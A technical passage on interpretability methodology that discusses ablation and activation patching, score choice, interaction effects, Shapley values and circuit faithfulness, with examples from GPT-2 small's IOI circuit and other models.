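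Take an input of 1 and a donor input of 5, so $h = (1, 0, 1)$ and $h' = (5, 0, 5)$. Patching the third unit gives an output of 5, matching the donor's output. Patching along the sum of the first two directions gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is also 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This patch uses the difference in the first unit between the two inputs to change the second unit, which changes the output. Neither unit affects the output when the network runs normally.

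Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same thing in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. They patched between prompts that differ only in which name comes first, to make the model choose the wrong name. They used DAS to find one direction in the layer 8 MLP, which is not part of the known circuit, and another in the residual stream after that layer. They measured the average percentage by which each patch reduced the logit difference. A figure above 100% means the model on average came to prefer the wrong name.

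| What they patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| the DAS direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| the direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| the whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The "disconnected part" of the MLP direction is the part that the MLP's output weights map to zero. For the residual stream, it is the part that has no effect on where the three name movers attend.

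Patching the MLP's whole activation slightly raised the model's confidence in the right name, while patching one direction inside it lowered that confidence a lot. So the sign of the effect depends on how much of the MLP the experimenter replaces. The MLP direction also loses most of its effect without its disconnected part, as a hidden pathway would, but the residual stream direction doesn't. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so such a direction can exist even in an untrained MLP.

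Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" because activations naturally vary in some directions that the next layer ignores, so a direction that describes the model correctly can also have a disconnected part. They apply the test to the third unit of the toy network, which does the copying. Removing its disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this shorter vector raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so by that standard the correct direction would also count as an illusion.

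This calculation depends on the vector's length. Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales the remaining vector to length 1, and they expect this to make the failure worse. But in their example, rescaling removes the failure, because the output becomes exactly 5. The misleading direction also passes the rescaled test, since removing its disconnected part leaves a vector along the same line. So the toy network can't show whether the test separates good directions from bad ones. GPT-2 small is more informative, because the test gave very different results for the two directions there.

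Wu and colleagues also question whether the MLP direction does anything worth explaining, since patching it made the model choose the wrong name only 4.2% of the time. Their own search gave similar results, with success rates of about 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models to study how often interventions work through them. The pathways are inactive on every test prompt, so they don't change the models' normal answers, and switching them off shows which interventions relied on them. When Liu and Chen ran DAS on a pronoun task in models with pathways visible in single neurons, 81% to 100% of its successes came mainly through the planted pathways. Apparently, a search that rewards only the right output will use any pathway that produces it.

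The distance between an altered activation and its nearest natural neighbour didn't identify these cases. On the pronoun task, using this distance to separate successes that depended on a planted pathway from other successes gave a ROC-AUC of only 0.21 to 0.46, worse than guessing. The misleading interventions tended to stay closer to natural activations than the sound ones.

Liu and Chen had more success with a test of the later layers. They forced every later neuron to stay within the range of values it takes on natural prompts with the same answer, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. The test worked well (ROC-AUC of 0.82 to 1.00) when the pathway pushed single neurons out of their range, but it was much less reliable when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination of values was unnatural.

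In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their natural range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure reached about 30% for subject–verb agreement, but that experiment was designed to provoke the problem by preventing DAS from using the directions that carry the genuine signal. The hidden pathways this test can detect therefore seem rare in ordinary patching and more common when an optimizer searches for a direction. The true rates could be higher, because the test often misses unnatural combinations of activations.

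### When two scores disagree

Makelov and Wu disagree partly about the score. The patch along the MLP direction removed 46.7% of the logit difference but flipped only 4.2% of the answers. Makelov and colleagues consider the first number more informative because several units usually contribute to one answer, and three patches of this size would be enough to change it. This assumes the three effects add up, which they often don't in this circuit.

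Wu and colleagues object that the logit difference can fall by a large percentage without a meaningful change in the model's behavior. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about half, from 0.02 to 0.01, but the model behaves as before. Their warning is right in general but doesn't apply here, because the average logit difference on IOI prompts is about 3.5. A 46.7% drop is therefore roughly 1.6 points, which divides the odds of the right name over the wrong one by about five.

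A different choice of score can also reverse a unit's sign, because the logit difference compares only two tokens and ignores the rest of the vocabulary. Suppose the model chooses among three tokens, "Mary" is right, and "John" is the wrong answer in the logit difference:

| | Logit with the unit | Logit without it | Probability with the unit | Probability without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | 2.0 | 2.0 | 67% | 36% |
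| John | 1.0 | 0.0 | 24% | 5% |
| them | 0.0 | 2.5 | 9% | 59% |

Removing the unit raises the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" from 1 to 2, so the unit hurts by this score. But the probability of "Mary" falls from 67% to 36%, and "them" becomes the model's first choice, so the unit helps by probability or accuracy. The scores disagree because the unit slightly raises the logit of "John" and strongly lowers that of "them", and the logit difference measures only the effect on "John".

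Other tokens probably matter on the real task too, because GPT-2 small's reported accuracy is lower than the share of IOI prompts on which it prefers the right name to the wrong one. A head that promotes names in general, raising both logits equally, would not change the logit difference, but it could make "Mary" considerably more probable. Ignoring such a head helps in studying how the model chooses between the two names, but it would hide why the model produces a name at all.

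Probability has a different limitation, as it can understate a unit's contribution when the correct token is already far ahead. If there are only two possible tokens and the correct one's logit is 8 points higher, removing a unit that contributes 3 of those points lowers the correct token's probability only from 99.97% to 99.3%. The logit difference falls from 8 to 5, and accuracy doesn't change because the correct token still ranks first.

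Li and Janson compare the ablated model's predictions with the intact model's instead of with the right answers, so their score can't show that a unit is harmful. Removing L10H7, the copy-suppression head, improves performance on IOI prompts, but their score would count that improvement as damage.

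## What an ablation or patching result supports

Every ablation or patching result is a difference in one score between two runs, measured for one unit with one replacement value and one set of prompts. Researchers usually want to conclude more broadly that the unit is unimportant, performs the task, does harm, or is sufficient for the behaviour. Each of these conclusions needs its own extra evidence.

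### "Removing it changes nothing, so it is unimportant"

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces the problem with this inference to a definition of causation. Most causal methods in interpretability use the philosopher David Lewis's definition, under which an event depends on a cause if it happens when the cause occurs and would not have happened otherwise. In a standard counterexample, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, each hard enough to break it. If only one of them had thrown, the bottle would still have broken, so by this test neither throw caused the break. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and it is the OR case from the toy examples.

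In a related case called preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's would have hit a moment later. Mueller puts backup heads and the Hydra effect in this category. He writes that ablating one component at a time would reveal the first cause but not the backup. This is true only if the backup doesn't fully replace the first cause. In the IOI circuit, removing all three name movers at once lowered the logit difference by just 5%, so a search with a strict threshold could miss the name movers too.

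Preemption is easier to uncover than overdetermination because an experimenter who already knows one of the causes can remove it and see which other units start to matter, as conditional co-ablation does. With overdetermination, the experimenter has no known cause to start from. Mueller therefore recommends also inserting a unit's active value where the unit is normally inactive, and counting the unit as a cause if either removal stops the behaviour or insertion produces it. With a matched pair of prompts, this means running both noising and denoising.

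Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, since contributions usually add up and each has a measurable effect. The name mover head L9H9 in GPT-2 small is fairly close to an example. Denoising it restores 2.58 points of logit difference, but corrupting it in the clean run lowers the difference by only 0.29.

A unit can also matter to an intermediate step without affecting the output. In an example Mueller takes from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder.

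Similarly, Marks and colleagues had found a circuit in Pythia-70M for continuing numbered lists. It contained a layer 3 feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but nothing that explained how the model computes this feature. Mueller repeated the search using the feature's activation as the score instead of a logit difference. He found earlier features for particular numbers, lists of numbers and increasing sequences, some of which were missing from the original circuit.

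Finally, the score must have room to change. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, GPT-2 small answered 0% of the addition problems correctly, so no ablation could have lowered its accuracy. Its accuracy on a copying task was 99.5%, and at that level an ablation can make the model much less confident without changing any answer. In both cases, the log-probability of the right answer can still change.

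A null result supports only the claim that replacing this unit alone, with this value and on these prompts, did not measurably change this score.

### "Removing it hurts, so it performs the task"

This inference holds only if the code removes the intended unit. The faulty code in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* zeroed heads after the output projection, and it came from an existing program that nobody had audited. In DistilGPT2, a smaller version of GPT-2, the faulty code's results were again uncorrelated with the correct ones (r = 0.001). An automatic test can catch this error by checking that the ablation zeroes only the chosen head's part of the projection's input.

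Each prompt in the copying task listed four words and then repeated the first three, so the right next word was the fourth. With the correct ablation, the experimenter chose the five most influential heads on half of the 200 prompts and measured the effect of removing them on the other half. Removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by an average of 0.412, which cuts its probability by about a third. The average was 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for other heads from the same layers. In both comparisons, none of the 1,000 random draws had as large an average effect as the chosen five.

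These heads clearly matter for copying, but they may also matter for other tasks. To test this, the experimenter subtracted each head's effect on the addition problems. The remaining effect was 0.139, and about 8% of random sets did at least as well (p = 0.078). In a larger rerun, it fell to 0.056 (p = 0.274). Four of the five heads are in the first two layers, where removing a head can disturb almost everything that follows. It is possible to pass this specificity test, since the heads chosen in DistilGPT2 did.

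Removing random heads as a comparison doesn't control for the size of the disturbance, since removing a head with a large output changes the residual stream more. Kousar and Zia (2026) built a control for size in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*. MambaVision is an image classifier that combines attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which process image patches in sequence. Replacing a block's output with its average is equivalent to adding a vector to the residual stream. For the control, they shuffled this vector's coordinates before adding it at the same place. The shuffled vector has the same length but no longer matches what the block computed.

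| Blocks removed | Loss of accuracy | Loss from the shuffled control |
|---|---|---|
| L2B4 (attention) | 1.13 points | 1.29 points |
| L3B3 (attention) | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| all six Mamba blocks | 3.90 | 1.80 |
| all six attention blocks | 20.58 | 7.81 |

L2B4 would rank as the most important block in an ordinary ablation study, but a meaningless disturbance of the same size does at least as much damage. Its high rank therefore reflects a large disturbance at a sensitive place in the network. L2B4 may still compute something useful. Removing all six attention blocks together does seven times the total damage of removing each one alone, far more than the shuffled control, so the blocks' content matters, but mostly in combination.

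The shuffled control can show when a single block's content matters. In DeiT-Small, an image transformer without Mamba blocks, removing one layer's attention output lowered performance by up to 4.2 points more than shuffling it did. But shuffling can be too disruptive, because it moves large values into coordinates that are normally small. In DeiT-Small's first layer, shuffling lowered performance by 10.1 points, compared with 1.4 for the real ablation. Kousar and Zia therefore ran a second control on MambaVision that flips the signs of random coordinates but keeps their magnitudes, and it gave similar results.

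The number of repetitions also matters. With one random shuffle, the first block of Swin-T, another comparison model, seemed to lose 1.65 points more under the real ablation, but the difference was only 0.32 with ten shuffles.

### "Removing it helps, so it is harmful"

The copy-suppression head L10H7 lowers the score on IOI prompts but reduces the average loss on web text, and its effect on IOI may become positive once the name movers are removed. It would therefore be wrong to call the head harmful without naming the task and the state of the network.

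In real models as well as toy examples, whether removing a unit helps or hurts can depend on the score used. Removing block L3B3 from MambaVision lowers accuracy by 0.23 points but raises the average log-probability of the right class. Kousar and Zia attribute such disagreements to underconfidence, since the intact model is right 82% of the time but gives its first choice an average probability of 61%. An intervention that makes the model more confident can improve the log-probability even if it adds a few mistakes.

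Small improvements also occur by chance. In the copying experiment, about 5% of random sets of heads showed an average rise in log-probability of 0.033 or more when their heads were removed one at a time. An experimenter who tests all 144 heads and reports the few whose removal helps should check those heads on new prompts.

If the aim is to repair a model, the relevant test is how well it performs with all the chosen units removed. Ghorbani and Zou (2020) ran this test in *Neuron Shapley* on a face recognition model that was less accurate for Black women. They zeroed the few filters (groups of neurons that detect the same pattern across an image) most responsible for the accuracy gap. The gap shrank, and overall accuracy fell only slightly. This result supports the repair even if some of the filters would not be harmful in another network state.

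### "Patching it restores the behaviour, so it is sufficient"

Denoising can restore the behaviour only because the rest of the network still performs the other computations the behaviour needs. The clean activation may also contain the result of all the upstream computation, as it does for the neuron in the "Nobel Peace" example.

In a weaker test, researchers sometimes ablate a head and then restore its own activation on the same prompt. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) compares this with moving the activation to a different prompt, using three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and simple questions about numbers, dates and times.

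One head in Qwen2.5-7B seemed to have a clear role in adding and subtracting clock times. Quirke ablated the head, then restored its activation at the prompt's tokens only, which repaired 82% of the damage. Restoring it at the answer's tokens repaired 6%. Restoring it everywhere would undo the ablation and repair all the damage, so the 82% shows where the head's output matters but not what information it carries.

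Quirke then moved the head's activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. If the activation carried the instruction to add, the addition answer should have become more probable. Its log-probability rose by 1.209, but it rose more, by 1.338, in a control where both prompts asked for the same operation. The activation seems to carry general information about the prompt rather than the operation. The published comparison includes eight heads or sets of heads that showed strong repair on the same prompt, and none of them cleanly transferred a computation.

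The failed transfers don't prove that these models lack a portable representation of the operation. Quirke ran the full test on only about 8 of 15 combinations of model and task. The test may also be too weak to detect a real representation when the prompt explicitly asks for a different task. A task representation already known to be portable had no effect in that situation, although it raised success from 26.7% to 80% when the prompt left the task open.

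Ablation and patching can also favour different sets of heads. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, an October 2026 study, the researchers gave Pythia-410M prompts containing 200 symbols, each either B or C. They measured how the number of Bs changed the model's preference between two answer words. If $\Delta$ is this change in the intact model, $\Delta_{\text{abl}}$ the change after zeroing a set of heads, and $\Gamma$ the change produced by replacing the heads' outputs with their averages from the other count, then

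$$\text{removal} = 1 - \frac{|\Delta_{\text{abl}}|}{|\Delta|}, \qquad \text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{|\Delta - \Gamma|}{|\Delta|}$$

with recovery averaged over both directions of patching. A score of 1 is perfect on either test. The researchers compared heads chosen for both scores with equally many heads chosen by a simpler sensitivity measure:

| Order of the symbols | Chosen for both scores: removal / recovery | Chosen by sensitivity: removal / recovery |
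|---|---|---|
| all Bs first | 0.906 / 0.974 | 0.920 / 0.960 |
| all Cs first | 0.655 / 0.759 | 0.704 / 0.648 |
| alternating | 0.916 / 0.914 | 0.934 / 0.831 |
| random | 0.866 / 0.823 | 0.895 / 0.716 |

In every row, the heads found by the sensitivity method score better under ablation and worse under patching. The differences are modest, but which method looks better depends on the test. Ablation may reduce the count effect by disrupting the network in general. Patching may reproduce the effect even though other heads would have preserved it after an ablation.

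The removal score also does not detect reversals. If zeroing the heads turned $\Delta$ into $-\Delta$, the score would be 0, the same as if zeroing them had no effect. The signed value of $\Delta_{\text{abl}}$ distinguishes the two cases.

### Averaging over the states of the other units

Since a unit's effect depends on which other units are present, one option is to measure it in every state and take the average. Game theorists use the Shapley value for this, a rule for dividing a group's earnings among its members. Ghorbani and Zou applied it to neurons. For a network with a set $N$ of $n$ units, let $V(S)$ be its performance when only the units in $S$ are intact. The value of unit $i$ is

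$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

The numerator is the gain from switching on unit $i$ when the units in $S$ are already on. The formula averages this gain over all sets of the same size and then over all sizes. An equivalent procedure is to switch the units on one by one in random order, record the gain when unit $i$ comes on, and average over many orders.

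The Shapley values of a network's units add up to the difference in performance between the full network and one with every unit ablated. Two interchangeable units get the same value, and a unit that never changes the score gets zero. Shapley values can also identify important units in practice. Ghorbani and Zou estimated them for the 17,216 filters of the image classifier Inception-v3. Removing the ten filters with the highest values lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top twenty lowered it to 8%. Removing twenty random filters did not change accuracy.

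A Shapley value of zero doesn't mean that a unit never changes the score. Ghorbani and Zou use the example of two neurons that improve performance if both are present or both are absent, and harm it if only one is present. Adding the first neuron changes the score by −1 if the second is absent and by +1 if the second is present. These changes average to 0, so the first neuron gets the same Shapley value as a neuron whose weights are all zero.

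With two units, the general rule is easy to derive. Let $e_1$ be A's effect with B present and $e_0$ its effect with B removed. Then

$$\phi_A = \frac{e_1 + e_0}{2}, \qquad e_1 = \phi_A + g, \qquad e_0 = \phi_A - g, \qquad g = \frac{e_1 - e_0}{2}$$

The part of A's effect that depends on B is $+g$ in one state of B and $-g$ in the other, so it always averages to zero across the two states. In exclusive-or, this part is A's entire effect, so A's average effect is zero.

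The IOI measurements by Vaidyanathan and colleagues show how much the average can hide. Each row treats two units or groups as the only players and leaves the rest of the network intact:

| Unit or group | Other player | Effect with the other present | Effect with the other removed | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L11H2 | name movers | −0.36 | +0.24 | −0.06 |
| L10H7 | name movers | −1.25 | +0.27 | −0.49 |
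| 118 heads outside the circuit | the circuit | +1.44 | −1.08 | +0.18 |

L11H2 looks almost irrelevant, although it clearly hurts in one state and helps in the other. A Shapley value over all 144 heads would average over many more states and could be quite different, but it would still be a single number.

Neuroscientists face the same problem with lesions. In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) used a small network that plays an arcade game because they could lesion all its nodes and links, singly and in combination. *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* illustrates the logic with an orchestra. One violinist has a small Shapley value because the others cover for a missing player, but the string section's values add up to a large number. A player who makes mistakes has a negative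 value.

Exact Shapley values are impractical to compute for large networks because each added unit doubles the number of sets. Ghorbani and Zou sampled random orders of filters instead. They also skipped states in which so many filters were missing that the network barely worked, and counted the gain there as zero. This saves a lot of computation but ignores what a unit does in a badly damaged network.

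Researchers can keep the information that the average loses by reporting interactions alongside the values, as *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping* does in its method for stroke patients. Reporting the smallest and largest gains, as Aghilar and colleagues recommend, would also reveal a change of sign.

### How stable a circuit's faithfulness score is

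Researchers usually test a circuit by ablating everything outside it and measuring how much of the behaviour survives, which they call faithfulness. The 87% figure for the IOI circuit is one such score. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used different replacement values and token positions, and in their experiment the same 26 heads preserved only about 60% of the intact logit difference, assuming that difference was about 3.6. A faithfulness score therefore depends on how the ablation is done as well as on the circuit.

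Vaidyanathan and colleagues cite Miller and colleagues (2024) and Méloux and colleagues (2026) as reporting similar variability across ablation methods, prompts and subsamples of the data. Quirke describes a related result by Méloux and colleagues, who treat finding a circuit as a statistical estimation problem. They found that effects measured on single inputs vary so much that common methods return different circuits when the inputs or settings change.

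Interactions help explain this, because a new replacement value or set of prompts can change both the effect of ablating each unit alone and all the interactions among the units.

A circuit can also get a good faithfulness score because the effects of the components it omits cancel out. If it leaves out one head that adds 0.5 to the logit difference and another that subtracts 0.5, the score may be perfect even though two active heads are missing. Reporting the score for each prompt, with several replacement values, would reveal some of these cases.

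### Should importance scores leave interactions out?

Researchers could try to remove interactions from importance scores. Vaidyanathan and colleagues acknowledge that describing a unit's role independent of the rest of the network requires controlling for interactions. Denoising does this in one sense, because its result excludes the interaction between the unit and its bypass.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue against making this the general rule, because each ranking misses a real part of the IOI circuit. The nine heads that detect the repeated name all rank in the top 26 under noising, but between 19 and 139 under denoising. The four backup heads that resemble name movers rank between 4 and 12 under denoising, but between 15 and 128 under noising. They prefer to report interactions as findings, as epidemiologists do when a treatment helps one group and harms another.

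Interactions are sometimes small enough to ignore. Vaidyanathan and colleagues note that Vig and colleagues assumed in 2020 that there were none, after finding that noising and denoising gave nearly the same results on prompts that differed only in a pronoun. But on another gender-bias task from the same work, the noising and denoising rankings of heads correlated at only 0.603, so the assumption needs checking for each task.

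The Shapley value gives each unit a single number by splitting each interaction equally among the units involved. That is reasonable for choosing which filters to prune, where you need to rank the filters and can test the pruned network afterwards. But the value is a poor summary of what a unit does, because a unit that hurts with B and helps without B can get the same value as a unit that does nothing. The case for reporting interactions is therefore stronger for claims about mechanisms. However, nobody can measure every interaction in a large network, and an interaction between two units with mixed functions may have no simple interpretation.

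### A protocol for two units

For a given replacement value, an experimenter can completely measure the interaction between two units with only four runs per prompt. For example, the experimenter can test whether head A's effect depends on an earlier head B.

1. Test the code on one head and confirm that it changes only that head's output.
2. Choose A and B on one set of prompts and measure them on another.
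3. Run each new prompt with both heads intact, with A replaced, with B replaced, and with both replaced. Take A's replacement value from an unaltered run and use it in both states of B, so that the comparison itself doesn't change.
4. Subtract to get A's effect with B intact and with B replaced. Record both signs for each prompt.
5. Repeat everything with a different replacement value.
6. Repeat the runs with a control in place of B's ablation: the same change to B's output with its coordinates shuffled, averaged over at least ten shuffles.

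Here is an invented set of results, with the logit difference as the score:

| Replacement value | State of B | Score with A | Score without A | Effect of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| from a matched prompt | intact | 3.0 | 3.4 | −0.4 |
| from a matched prompt | replaced | 2.0 | 1.7 | +0.3 |
| average | intact | 3.0 | 3.3 | −0.3 |
| average | replaced | 2.2 | 2.0 | +0.2 |
| from a matched prompt | shuffled control | 2.3 | 2.6 | −0.3 |

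A's effect changes sign with both replacement values, but not when B's output changes by the same amount in a meaningless direction. The signs on 200 prompts, using the matched-prompt replacement, show how general the reversal is:

| | A helps without B | A hurts without B |
|---|---|---|
| A hurts with B | 130 | 40 |
| A helps with B | 20 | 10 |

If the confidence intervals of the average effects exclude zero, the experimenter can write: "On average, A lowers the logit difference on these prompts when B is intact and raises it when B's output is replaced. The effect reversed in this direction on 130 of 200 prompts." The results don't show that A is a backup for B, or that A computes anything different when B's output is replaced. Showing either would require recording A's attention and output in both states.

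Other outcomes support different sentences:

| Outcome | What the experimenter can write |
|---|---|
| A helps in both states, and more without B | "A helps with or without B, and ablating A alone understates what it can contribute." |
| A helps with B but has no measurable effect without it | "A's contribution to this score depends on B." |
| A has no measurable effect in either state | "Replacing A did not change this score, with or without B." |
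| A's average effect is near zero, but its signs differ between prompts | "A helps on some prompts and hurts on others." |
| The sign depends on the replacement value | "A helps relative to one replacement value and hurts relative to the other." |
| The shuffled control also reverses A's effect | "A's effect reverses when the network is disturbed at B, whether or not the disturbance matches what B computes." |
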